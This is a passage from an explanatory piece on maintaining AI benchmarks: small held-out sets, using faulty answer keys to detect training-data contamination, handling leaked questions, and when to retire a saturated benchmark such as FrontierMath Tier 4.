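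This is weak evidence in either direction because the held-out sets are small. Epoch AI withheld the solutions to 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, so the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A developer would need nearly 400 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point gap at the usual 5% significance level.

Wrong answer keys can also help detect whether a model has trained on the benchmark. A model that knows the subject should disagree with these keys, so one that keeps matching them may have seen them. On the preference benchmarks, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys that the four-parameter method had flagged, while its peers agreed with 38%. Skywork's developers had trained the model on 40 million pairs of replies from public datasets, which may have included some of the benchmark items. Land and Bikel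 point out that a model could also have learned the same faulty preferences some other way, so the result justifies inspecting the training data but doesn't prove a leak. Benchmark developers who correct a key should keep the old one, because a model that still gives the old answer should have its training data inspected too.

Once an answer has leaked, the developer should remove the question from the ranking for every model, since it is rarely possible to know which companies trained on it. Replacing it with a new question of similar difficulty keeps the test the same length. Changing the numbers in the old question takes less work, but a model may have memorised the method as well as the answer. Some answers can be found from the start. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a shortcut in a 2011 paper.

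A benchmark's developer can keep a question that every leading model answers correctly, because it can still show that a new version of a model has lost an ability. The developer should stop using the benchmark to compare leading models when the best models make too few errors to be ranked, or when most of the errors counted against them turn out to be mistakes in the benchmark.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 was close to that point on the day it was corrected. Fable 5 scored 88%, or about 36 of the 41 private problems, so a better model could beat it on only five. Epoch AI's next benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, had no answer key to leak when it was released, but each problem loses that protection as soon as someone publishes a proof.
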